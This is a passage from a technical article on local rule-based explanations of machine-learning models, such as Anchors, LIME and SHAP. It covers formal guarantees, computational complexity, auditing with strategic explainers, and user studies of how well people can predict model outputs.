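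Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues address that problem in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* by excluding combinations that contradict the data. A program first searches the dataset for rules with no exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". The solver then ignores any input that breaks one of these rules.

This can make explanations shorter. Suppose nobody has a guarantor, and everyone with a high income has a clean record while everyone with a low income has a past default. For this population, "high income" has no possible exception and becomes an abductive explanation. Contrastive examples become longer because changing income alone would describe a person who can't exist, so the smallest possible change involves both income and default record.

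Yu and colleagues tested 62 versions of 24 datasets. The versions differed in how they divided numerical features into intervals. The table shows the share of explanations that had no exceptions, first over all combinations of features and then after the exclusions.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
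| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |

Most of the exceptions to anchors therefore involved combinations that never occur in the data. The corrected figures are still approximate. A rule that holds throughout the training data may exclude a rare but real person, which would make Anchors look better than it is, while impossible combinations that the rules don't exclude would make it look worse. On test data, these rules were over 99% accurate on average. For SHAP, the researchers counted every feature whose weight supported the output, and a long list is more likely to be sufficient, so its high scores don't make it the best method.

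Even after the exclusions, more than a quarter of anchors had an exception. A rule with a precision of 0.95 can have exceptions, so this doesn't show whether Anchors estimated its rules' precision correctly. A fairer test would measure that precision under a realistic distribution of inputs.

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) comes closer to such a test. The researchers trained a generative model on images of handwritten digits and used it to fill in the pixels that an explanation left open. For a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 5s, the precision of anchors under the model's distribution was far below the required 0.95. Anchors had searched under a different distribution, so its own estimates may have been accurate, but they would still mislead users who want to know how the classifier treats realistic digits. This criticism seems stronger than the one about rare exceptions,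 because it applies to the kind of precision that Anchors is meant to provide.

### Allowing a small share of exceptions

Rules without exceptions can become too long to be useful. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research suggesting that most people can consider only four or five interacting variables at once. In their example, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, including income, debt ratio, account age and citizenship. Income and debt ratio alone are enough if the user accepts that 2% of matching applicants would get a different decision.

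Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call such explanations $\delta$-relevant sets. For models with yes-or-no features and outputs, a set $S$ is $\delta$-relevant if

$$P\left(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\right)\ge\delta,$$

where all inputs $z$ are equally likely. Here $\delta$ plays the role of the precision threshold $\tau$ in Anchors and is not a risk of error. The lender's rule "high income", for example, is 0.75-relevant. The formula is the one for an anchor with a uniform $D$, but the aim is to find the smallest set instead of the rule with the largest coverage.

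Allowing exceptions makes explanations shorter but harder to find. Greedy deletion becomes unreliable because adding a condition can now lower precision. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the algorithm deletes conditions from the original applicant's full description in the same order as before. Deleting either "high income" or "no past default" lowers precision to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps both. It then deletes "no guarantor" and returns the other two conditions, although either one alone has a precision of 3/4. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) extends duality to this setting by replacing contrastive examples with sets of features that, when altered, change the output with more than a given probability.

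Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for thresholds from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of at most $k$ features exists is complete for the complexity class $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$. The NP part comes from having exponentially many sets to consider, and the PP part from checking even one set, which requires working out what share of all matching inputs get the same output. Checking a set is easier with a threshold of 1, because a single exception rules it out.

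Sampling largely removes the counting difficulty if the user accepts either decision on borderline sets. Suppose an algorithm must accept sets with a precision of at least 0.95 and reject those at or below 0.90, but may do either in between. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,400 random inputs are enough to make the right decision with 95% confidence, however many features the model has.

The search through the sets remains hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any positive number. Returning all $d$ features already comes within a factor of $d$, so an efficient algorithm can't guarantee much better. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) describes this limit on approximation as the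 more relevant result in practice, since users rarely need the smallest set.

These are worst-case results, so a trained model may be easier to explain than the hardest possible one. But Koriche and colleagues report that finding a small probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for models as simple as decision trees, and that the same limit on approximation applies. Their main positive result is an efficient algorithm that approximates a relaxed version of the problem for linear models.

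### Practical methods

Practical methods do not guarantee finding the smallest set. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* uses a beam search to find a limited number of pixels that make the original output as likely as possible. With a limit of 30 pixels, it took 347 seconds per image on 16 processor threads, compared with 454 seconds for Anchors. Finding explanations as short as the anchors took 45 seconds.

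Koriche and colleagues replace sets of features with short linear formulas. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and give a weight $w_i$ to at most $k$ features. The weighted sum must equal the model's output for the input being explained. In one example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation is that a low debt ratio takes 3 points off while a short credit history adds 11. A set of the two features wouldn't show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

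The ideal formula would have the lowest relevance error, which for a classifier is the probability that an input with the same weighted sum gets a different output. Finding it for a neural network is again $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-hard. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, the average squared difference between the formula and the model on altered copies of the input (divided by 4 to keep it between 0 and 1). They prove that

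$$\text{relevance error}\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\times\text{fidelity error},$$

where $\sigma$ controls how closely the copies resemble the original. Each feature keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, so a copy matches the original on all $k$ features with probability $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$. Every such copy has the same weighted sum as the original. Even if all of the fidelity error came from inputs with that sum, the error among them could be no larger than the total divided by this probability.

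For five features and $\sigma=0$, which makes all inputs equally likely, the factor is 32, so a fidelity error of 0.01 guarantees only that the relevance error is at most 0.32. With $\sigma=3$, the factor falls to 1.28 and the limit to about 0.013, but each feature changes in fewer than 5% of copies, so the guarantee is strong only close to the original input.

Both algorithms the paper proposes treat the model as a black box, and both had lower relevance error than LIME in the paper's experiments. One finds the provably best formula for the sampled copies within seconds on small and medium-sized datasets, but can't certify the result on the largest ones. The other is faster and works on datasets of every size tested, but its guarantee is weaker.

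### The size of model a solver can handle

Marques-Silva lists decision trees, decision lists, random forests and boosted trees among the models with efficient methods for proving that a rule holds for every input, but in 2023 he still described scaling to neural networks as a problem.

The networks in the studies above were very small. Narodytska and colleagues used networks with about 25 neurons per layer, yet the logical formulas for them contained up to 75,000 variables and 290,000 constraints. Yu and colleagues' largest network had layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons. At this scale, proof was faster than sampling, with an abductive explanation taking 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 11.4 seconds for Anchors.

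The researchers chose these sizes for their experiments and did not test how large a network the solvers could handle. All the networks were binarised, which makes them easier to translate into logic than ordinary networks with real-valued weights. Exact probabilistic explanations are even harder to compute, and in 2026 Koriche and colleagues described their neural-network version of the problem as well beyond modern exact solvers. Sampling needs only the model's outputs, so it has no comparable limit on size.

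## What precision and coverage guarantees leave out

A solver can prove that a rule has no exceptions, but even perfect precision may mean little. A rule that lists every feature of an input always has a precision of 1, because only that input satisfies it. Koriche and colleagues point out that this makes Anchors' precision threshold trivial to meet. The algorithm can keep adding conditions until the rule passes, with no guaranteed limit on how many it adds.

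### A limit on length

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) describes a black-box algorithm that limits a rule's length as well as its errors. The algorithm works on models with yes-or-no features and outputs, and it assumes all inputs are equally likely. The paper calls a set of features an $\varepsilon$-error certificate for $x$ if it has a precision of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

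The limit on length depends on the model's average certificate complexity, $C(f)$, which is the number of features in the shortest abductive explanation, averaged over all possible inputs. In the original lender example, the four kinds of applicant with a guarantor need one feature each. The other four need two, such as "low income, no guarantor" for a refusal, so $C(f)$ is 1.5.

The theorem covers an input drawn uniformly at random. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm returns an $\varepsilon$-error certificate whose size is at most polynomial in $C(f)$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The running time and the number of queries are polynomial in the same quantities and in $d$, the number of features. The limit on size doesn't depend on $d$, so adding irrelevant features doesn't raise it.

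Anchors has no such protection. Suppose a model has 100 features and outputs yes when exactly one of two particular features is true. Conditions on those two features always make a perfect rule. But any single condition has a precision of 1/2, whether or not the model uses that feature, so greedy search can't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. It adds conditions at random until it happens to pick one of the two, and then adding the other makes the rule perfect. The average rule has about 35 conditions, and the longest has all 100. Blanc and colleagues note that beam search fails on similar examples.

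Their algorithm is also greedy, but it chooses features by noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each feature is redrawn at random with a small probability $p$. At each step it adds the feature that reduces this sensitivity most, on average over the feature's two values. In the example with $p=0.1$, each feature flips with probability 0.05, so the model's noise sensitivity is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Fixing either relevant feature lowers it to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant one doesn't change it, so the algorithm picks a relevant feature at its first step.

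These choices define a decision tree that approximates the whole model, and the rule for $x$ is the path that $x$ takes through it. The algorithm builds only that path. A tree with 20 questions on each path can have over a million leaves, but explaining one input requires working out only 20 questions. Because all the rules come from one tree, two different rules never apply to the same input and cannot conflict as anchors can.

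The guarantee is an average over inputs because the tree only has to match the model on most of them. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the proof requires the two to agree on all but 0.5% of inputs. The disagreements may be concentrated in a few leaves, and the rules from those leaves may be poor. However, at most 5% of inputs can reach leaves with a disagreement rate above 10%, since otherwise the total would exceed 0.5%. The tree can also be wrong about the explained input itself, but only for at most 0.5% of inputs. Together, these failures affect at most 5.5% of inputs, which is within the 10% that $\delta$ allows.

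This $\delta$ is mainly the share of inputs on which the algorithm can fail, whereas in Anchors it is the risk of an unlucky sample. Someone with an unusual application might always be in that share. But the algorithm tests each rule on fresh samples before returning it, so such a person would usually get no explanation rather than a bad one.

The theorem also avoids the hardness results described earlier by allowing some failures. Those results concern finding a nearly smallest set for any given input, whereas Blanc and colleagues compare a rule's length only with the model's average complexity. But their bound is far too loose to predict the length of actual rules. Combining the steps of the proof gives a bound that grows with the thirtieth power of $1/\varepsilon$, and for $\varepsilon=0.05$ that factor alone is about $10^{39}$. The theorem shows that a rule's length need not depend on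 the number of features, but it doesn't guarantee a rule that a person could read.

### A guarantee for each input

The linear formulas of Koriche and colleagues come with a guarantee for each input $x$. The user fixes the maximum number of features, $k$, and the error varies. The guarantee assumes that all features are coded as +1 or −1, that the formula exactly matches the model's output for $x$, and that each feature flips independently with the same probability in the altered copies of $x$.

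The guarantee limits relevance error. For a classifier, this error is one minus precision, where the formula's weighted sum determines which inputs match. The algorithms instead minimise fidelity error, which is averaged over all the altered copies, matching or not.

The lender example shows that two formulas can have equal fidelity but unequal precision. Let approval be +1 and refusal −1, with the features coded the same way. One formula gives income and default record a weight of 1/2 each. The other gives income a weight of 1/2 and adds a constant of 1/2.

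| High income | No past default | Guarantor | Lender | Income and record | Income and constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no (the applicant) | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| no | no | no | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Both formulas give the correct value of 1 for the applicant. Each has a fidelity error of 1/4, found by squaring the differences from the lender's column, dividing by 4 and averaging. But the income-and-record formula equals 1 in two cases, both approvals, so its relevance error is 0. The income-and-constant formula equals 1 in four cases, one of them a refusal, so its relevance error is 1/4. No two-term formula has a lower fidelity error, so an algorithm that minimises fidelity error could return either.

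The guarantee doesn't help here, because with equally likely inputs and $k=2$ it only limits the relevance error to four times the fidelity error, which is 1.

For the slower of their two algorithms, Koriche and colleagues also show that the number of copies it needs grows only with $k$, the desired accuracy and the logarithm of the number of features. For the faster one, the number grows steeply as the copies get closer to $x$, which is where the guarantee is strongest. Neither result ensures that a good short formula exists. If the model's behaviour near $x$ depends on ten features in a complicated way, even the best formula with three will have a high fidelity error, so the limit will be weak.

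### Sufficiency and consistency

Precision and coverage guarantees each concern one explanation at a time, while Dasgupta and colleagues evaluate the whole system that produces explanations. They measure consistency, which is whether inputs that receive the same explanation get the same output, and sufficiency, which is whether all inputs that satisfy an explanation do. The two measures can differ because an input can satisfy a rule without receiving it as its explanation.

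For one input $x$, the local sufficiency of an anchor is the anchor's precision. Global sufficiency is the average of local sufficiency over random inputs, so for anchors it equals average precision:

$$\text{global sufficiency}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{prec}(A_x)\right],$$

where $A_x$ is the anchor for $x$. The equality requires both sides to use the same distribution. Dasgupta and colleagues use the inputs that the system meets in practice, which may differ from the altered copies that Anchors tests.

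At a threshold of 0.7, the original lender's eight kinds of applicant could receive these explanations:

| Applicants | Conditions given | Local sufficiency | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four with a guarantor | guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| high income, no past default, no guarantor | high income | 3/4 | 1 |
| the three who are refused | no guarantor | 3/4 | 1 |

Global sufficiency is 7/8 and global consistency is 1. Consistency is perfect because anyone who sees the conditions given to an applicant can work out the decision. Explanations that also stated the decision, as rules usually do, would always be consistent. Sufficiency is lower because the approved applicant without a guarantor also satisfies the condition used to explain the refusals. An average can also hide bad explanations. If nineteen rules are perfect and one is almost always wrong, their average precision is about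 0.95.

To estimate either measure, collect $n$ inputs with their outputs and explanations. For sufficiency, let $N_i$ be the number of inputs in the sample that satisfy the explanation of input $i$, including $i$ itself, and let $M_i$ be the number of those that get the same output as $i$. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,N_i>1}\frac{M_i-1}{N_i-1}.$$

In the consistency measure, $N_i$ instead counts the inputs that received the same explanation as $i$. For both measures, an explanation that matches no other input in the sample contributes zero, because the sample contains no evidence about it.

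Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the average squared error of this estimate is at most $4/n$ plus a term for explanations that the sample rarely covers. For the lender's three explanations that term is negligible, so 1,600 inputs keep the typical error to 0.05. A system with many different explanations needs a much larger sample. In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as both model and explanation, so its true score was 1, but the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 inputs.

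This method gives a poor score to the rule that lists every feature. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear classifier on film reviews and compared four ways of choosing words as an explanation, using samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Words in the explanation | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| the word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| the anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
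| the first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| all the words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An explanation that includes all the words scores 1 on both measures by definition, but it scored 0 here because no two reviews shared an explanation. Anchors that matched no other review also counted as zero, so the anchors' score of 0.61 does not directly measure their average precision.

A higher precision threshold makes this problem worse. For one person in the income dataset, raising Anchors' threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the rule's estimated sufficiency from 0.95 to 0.98. But the number of test cases that satisfied the rule fell from 7,438 to 1,690, and the number whose own explanation was that same rule fell from 2,364 to 53.

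When every explanation is different, no estimator can recover sufficiency from a sample alone. Dasgupta and colleagues show this by constructing two systems that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has a sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5. A user who can also query the model on new inputs can still test a single anchor by generating copies that satisfy it, as described earlier.

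Neither precision nor coverage measures what happens outside a rule. "High income, no past default" guarantees approval, but half of the six other kinds of applicant are approved too. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores a region by multiplying the share of inputs inside it that get the output being explained by the share outside it that don't. This rule scores 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, compared with 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 for "high income" alone and 1 × 3/7 = 3/7 for the full description of the applicant. The paper's algorithm searches for high-scoring regions, but it needs usable gradients from the model, so it isn't a black-box method.

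### When an anchor narrows down the model

An explanation can be accurate and still tell the user nothing new. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the example of explaining an output by repeating it. Their proposed test for whether an explanation adds information starts with a class of functions the model might belong to, such as all decision trees with at most three questions per path.

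Learning the output for $x$ eliminates every function in the class that gives a different output. Learning the explanation may eliminate more. The explanation is non-trivial if it eliminates at least one further function, and informative if the remaining class is also less complex. Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well a class $\mathcal{F}$ can match random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right].$$

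Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are random inputs, each label $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the supremum picks out the function that matches the labels best. This quantity is called Rademacher complexity. For functions with values between −1 and 1, it is 1 if the class can match any labels and 0 if the class contains only one function.

An anchor in their analysis consists of a rule and its exact precision. They prove that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth and the inputs are continuous, an anchor with a precision below 1 is never informative. Suppose the precision is 0.95 and someone assigns random labels to 1,000 inputs that satisfy the rule. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each input whose label contradicts the anchor and predict that label inside the box. If each box contains less than 0.005% of the rule's probability, together they contain less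 than 5%, and the tree can make exceptions elsewhere to bring the total to exactly 5%. The tree then matches every label and the anchor is still correct, so the anchor hasn't reduced the ability of decision trees to match random labels.

Günther and colleagues also prove that either of two conditions makes an anchor informative:

- The model is known to be a tree of limited depth. Such a tree has a limited number of leaves, and if it uses them all to match labels in one corner of the region, it can't also give the rest of the region the required mix of outputs. Some labels therefore become impossible, provided $n$ is large enough.
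- The anchor has a precision of exactly 1 and a coverage above zero. No remaining function can then give the opposite output across any part of the region with positive probability, however deep the tree. A rule that fixes every feature exactly doesn't qualify, because with continuous inputs its coverage is zero.

Sampling can't establish a precision of exactly 1, so meeting the second condition takes a formal proof, which is currently feasible only for some kinds of model. Günther and colleagues show that, for explanations based on gradients, it can also help to guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of $x$. They suggest that developers could disclose such properties along with their explanations, and they doubt that current local explanations without them are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

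The theorem holds even if the explainer is honest and can calculate everything exactly. However, the conclusion that nobody can learn anything tangible from such an explanation seems too strong for anchors. Every function consistent with a 0.95 anchor gives the stated output for 95% of inputs that satisfy the rule, so a user who predicts that output for a random new input satisfying the rule will be right 95% of the time. The original output alone supports no such prediction. Rademacher complexity doesn't capture this because it measures how well a class can match arbitrary labels on a finite sample. The theorem is more relevant to someone who needs to know the output for another particular input, or who wants to rule out a small group of people being treated differently.

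### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

An auditor often has to rely on explanations from the company under investigation. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider a company that keeps its model secret but answers queries with an output and an explanation. The auditor knows the type of model and wants to find out whether it uses a certain feature, such as gender. In their main analysis of anchors, they assume that the company is truthful, every anchor has a precision of 1 and the model is a linear classifier.

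Even then, the company can choose anchors that reveal nothing beyond the prediction. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves all incomes above some cutoff, but not that the cutoff is 30,000. The auditor asks about an income of 50,000, and the lender answers "approved, because income is at least 50,000". The rule has no exceptions, but the auditor could already infer it from the approval. The equally truthful rule "income above 30,000" would have revealed the cutoff. With more features, a company that uses a linear classifier without a constant term can return an anchor that contains only positive multiples of the queried input, because the classifier always gives these the same label.

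With such anchors, the auditor's algorithm needs about as many queries as learning the classifier without explanations, a number that grows in proportion to the number of features. Counterfactual explanations reveal far more. If the company returns the nearest input with the opposite output, the difference between the two inputs is proportional to the classifier's weights, so the auditor needs only one query to check whether the feature in question changed.

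Anchors do help the auditor when the company hasn't chosen them strategically. Yadav and colleagues simulated typical anchors as fixed-size boxes around each query, and gave the auditor up to 30 extra points from each box with the same output as the query. On the income dataset, the auditor reached a lower error with fewer than half the queries. The Anchors algorithm didn't produce these boxes, so its rules could save a different number of queries.

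Requiring the anchor with the largest coverage would exclude the lender's evasive answer. If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 80,000, "at least 50,000" covers 3/8 of applicants and "above 30,000" covers 5/8. But the auditor can't tell that a wider rule exists without making further queries. The company may also control the perturbation distribution, the cut points and the threshold. For example, the lender with two groups of applicants could avoid mentioning past defaults by testing its rules on the group in which they are rare. At a threshold of 0.95, it could then truthfully report "high income" with a precision of 0.96. An auditor should therefore make these choices in advance instead of accepting the company's.

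The company may also lie about its explanations while giving correct outputs. The auditor can check a claimed precision by sampling inputs that satisfy the rule and querying the model on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the precision to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 queries. The auditor could instead ignore the explanations and query random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. If changing that feature alters the output in at least 5% of pairs, 59 pairs are enough to find an example with 95% probability. Yadav and colleagues recommend this direct test when the company is likely to lie. Neither method can detect a company that answers every query with a substitute model, so they suggest having a trusted third party hold the real model and answer the auditor's queries.

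## Whether rules help people predict a model

An auditor can test a rule with thousands of queries, but most people who receive an explanation can only read it. To test whether reading it helps, researchers usually ask people to predict what the model will do with other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on simulated users and then on students, and anchors did well in both. Later studies found smaller benefits, partly because they gave people different tasks.

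### Simulated users

For the simulated users described in the first section, the results for each dataset and model were:

| Dataset | Model | Anchor precision | Precision, LIME applied everywhere | Anchor coverage | Coverage, LIME with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Incomes | boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Incomes | neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
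| Rearrests | logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrests | boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Rearrests | neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans | boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans | neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The last column gives results for LIME with its confidence cutoff tuned to match the anchors' precision. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried a cutoff based on distance from the explained input, but it gave worse results.

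A coverage of 1.1% means that an average anchor for the rearrest network applies to about one test case in 90. Understanding the whole model therefore requires several rules, preferably ones that cover different inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with a greedy procedure called submodular pick. It first takes the anchor that covers the most validation inputs, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining inputs. "Submodular" means that a rule adds less coverage as the set grows. For problems of this kind, the greedy choice always reaches at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the same number of rules.

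For the original lender, the procedure would start with "guarantor, therefore approve", which covers four of the eight kinds of applicant. It would next add "low income, no guarantor, therefore refuse", which covers two more. "High income, no past default" would add only one, because it applies to two kinds and the first rule already covers one of them. Two more rules are enough to cover the rest.

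In one of the experiments, ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about 50% of the test cases, although the average anchor covered 4.8%. Ten average anchors would cover 48% if none of them overlapped, so the procedure must have found anchors that covered unusually many cases, barely overlapped, or both. With submodular pick, anchors also covered more cases than LIME explanations at the same precision. With randomly chosen explanations, neither method was clearly better.

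A person's rules may also conflict with each other, which Ribeiro and colleagues expected to be rare. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their setup on the same three datasets, generated anchors for every validation input and found conflicts in every case. Anchors for random forests often had the fewest conflicts and those for logistic regression the most. These results come from comparing all the anchors with each other, so they don't show how often a user with ten selected rules would meet a conflict.

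### Students who could decline to answer

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and rearrest datasets, each student looked at ten predictions without explanations and predicted the model's output for ten test cases. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Each student saw anchors for one dataset and LIME explanations for the other.

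Students were told to make a prediction only when very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision here is the share of a student's predictions that were correct, and perceived coverage is the share of cases for which the student made a prediction.

| Explanations seen | Incomes: precision / perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction | Rearrests: precision / perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction |
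|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.8% / 79.6% | 29.8 | 83.1% / 63.5% | 35.7 |
| one from LIME | 68.3% / 89.2% | 28.5 | 98.1% / 55.4% | 24.6 |
| one anchor | 100.0% / 43.1% | 13.0 | 97.8% / 24.6% | 14.4 |
| two from LIME | 89.9% / 78.5% | 37.8 | 72.9% / 63.1% | 24.4 |
| two anchors | 87.4% / 62.3% | 10.5 | 95.8% / 45.4% | 19.2 |

The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two pictures. With one anchor, their precision was 93.0% for the first picture and 98.9% for the second, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. Predictions took 5.4 and 3.7 seconds with anchors, and 8.6 and 11.1 seconds with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 said they preferred anchors.

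These results depend heavily on students being allowed to decline to predict. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives the approximate share of all cases that students predicted correctly. After one explanation of the income model, this share was 61% with LIME and 43% with an anchor. It was also higher with LIME in the other five comparisons. But students with LIME were wrong in 28% of the income cases, while students with an anchor made no mistakes. Anchors therefore suit people for whom a wrong prediction is much worse than no prediction.

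Anchors would lose their clear advantage over LIME if the students had been forced to answer and had tossed a coin whenever they weren't sure. After one explanation, they would have got about 72% of the income cases right with anchors and 66% with LIME, but 62% of the rearrest cases with anchors and 77% with LIME. After two explanations, LIME would have led for incomes (81% to 73%) and anchors for rearrests (71% to 64%).

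The second anchor lowered precision on the income dataset from 100.0% to 87.4%. The share of cases students made predictions for rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of all cases they predicted correctly rose by only 11 points, so they may have started to apply the rules too broadly. On the rearrest dataset, the second anchor had a similar effect on perceived coverage but lowered precision by only two points.

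The sample is too small to say much about this difference. If half the students saw anchors for each dataset, the perfect score came from 13 people who made about 56 predictions in total. They answered in 43.1% of cases, whereas the average income anchor covered at most 10.7% of cases in the simulation. Either the study used unusually wide anchors or the students also relied on the ten examples they saw earlier.

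### When everyone has to answer

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had people predict the model's output in every case. They tested five explanation methods, including LIME and Anchors, on film reviews and the income dataset. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave over 2,100 answers.

In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the other test, participants saw an input and the model's output for it, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

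Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions for each class. Without this balance, people can do well by giving the true answer, because an accurate model usually gives it too. Ribeiro and colleagues' study did not control for this.

The table shows the change in accuracy after participants saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. The first two rows combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

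| Answers | Accuracy before | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| incomes | 70.74% | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| film reviews | 62.67% | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 |
| new inputs | 69.71% | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +0.86 ± 10.48 |
| altered inputs | 63.13% | +5.25 ± 10.59 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |

LIME's improvement on incomes was statistically significant, while none of the changes for Anchors was. But the margins of error are wide enough that Anchors could have improved accuracy on incomes by 13 points or reduced it by three. The margins for the two methods also overlap too much to establish that LIME is better than Anchors.

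Low coverage probably explains part of the weak result for new inputs. Hase and Bansal predicted incomes with the same type of network as Ribeiro and colleagues, whose anchors for that network covered 7.6% of test cases on average. Most anchors would therefore not apply to a given test case, and participants had to remember up to 16 of them. Hase and Bansal didn't use submodular pick because it didn't apply to all five methods, but they acknowledge that LIME and Anchors might have done better with it.

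The altered inputs caused a different problem. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The altered version began "A teary film", so the anchor no longer applied, and participants couldn't tell from the rule that the output had changed to negative. An anchor describes what is enough to keep an output, not what would change it, so a contrastive example would have been more useful here.

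Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Anchors averaged 3.86 for reviews and 4.99 for incomes, both lower than LIME. However, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions, so the students' preference for anchors in the earlier study is weak evidence that anchors helped them.

### Reading a rule and remembering it

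Rules seem to help more when people can see them while they answer. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed 340 online participants a small decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or a mixture of the two. Participants predicted how a neural network would classify mushrooms or wines from six features. The explanations were global surrogates, so participants used one tree throughout instead of a new rule for each input. The researchers chose test cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them.

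Participants predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines with the tree in view, but only 63.9% for each when they had to rely on memory. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to accuracy, and for wines, participants predicted better from memory of the weights (72.3%) than from memory of the tree (63.9%). For mushrooms, they predicted better with the tree in view (78.7%) than with the weights in view (65.6%), perhaps because the relationships in that dataset are less linear.

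Both formats were harder to use when participants had to change the network's output by altering one feature. For wines, they succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with the tree. For mushrooms, the two formats did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, so the results may overstate how well the general public would do.

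Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found that people can learn which feature matters without getting better at predicting the output. Participants imagined having diabetes and received advice from a fictitious system to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw rules, such as the temperature above which the advice would change, another saw similar past cases, and a third saw no explanations. Each experiment had 45 participants.

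In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations and then predicted the advice for 30 new ones without seeing explanations. Those who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor that decided the advice, but not at predicting the advice itself ($p=0.264$). They felt more strongly than the group without explanations that they understood the system, although across all participants this feeling was almost uncorrelated with correct predictions ($r=-0.007$).

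The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since people without explanations already identified the deciding factor almost 70% of the time. Several participants also said it was hard to apply what they had learned to new situations. The researchers wrote the rules by hand for a system that followed simple rules, so errors in a surrogate model or in a precision estimated from samples can't explain the result.

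Numerical ranges may be the useful part of a rule. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value and counterfactuals with a range of values. Only the counterfactuals with ranges improved people's understanding of the model significantly more than no explanation. A range resembles a condition in a rule, but the study didn't test anchors.

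### Comprehension, trust and following advice

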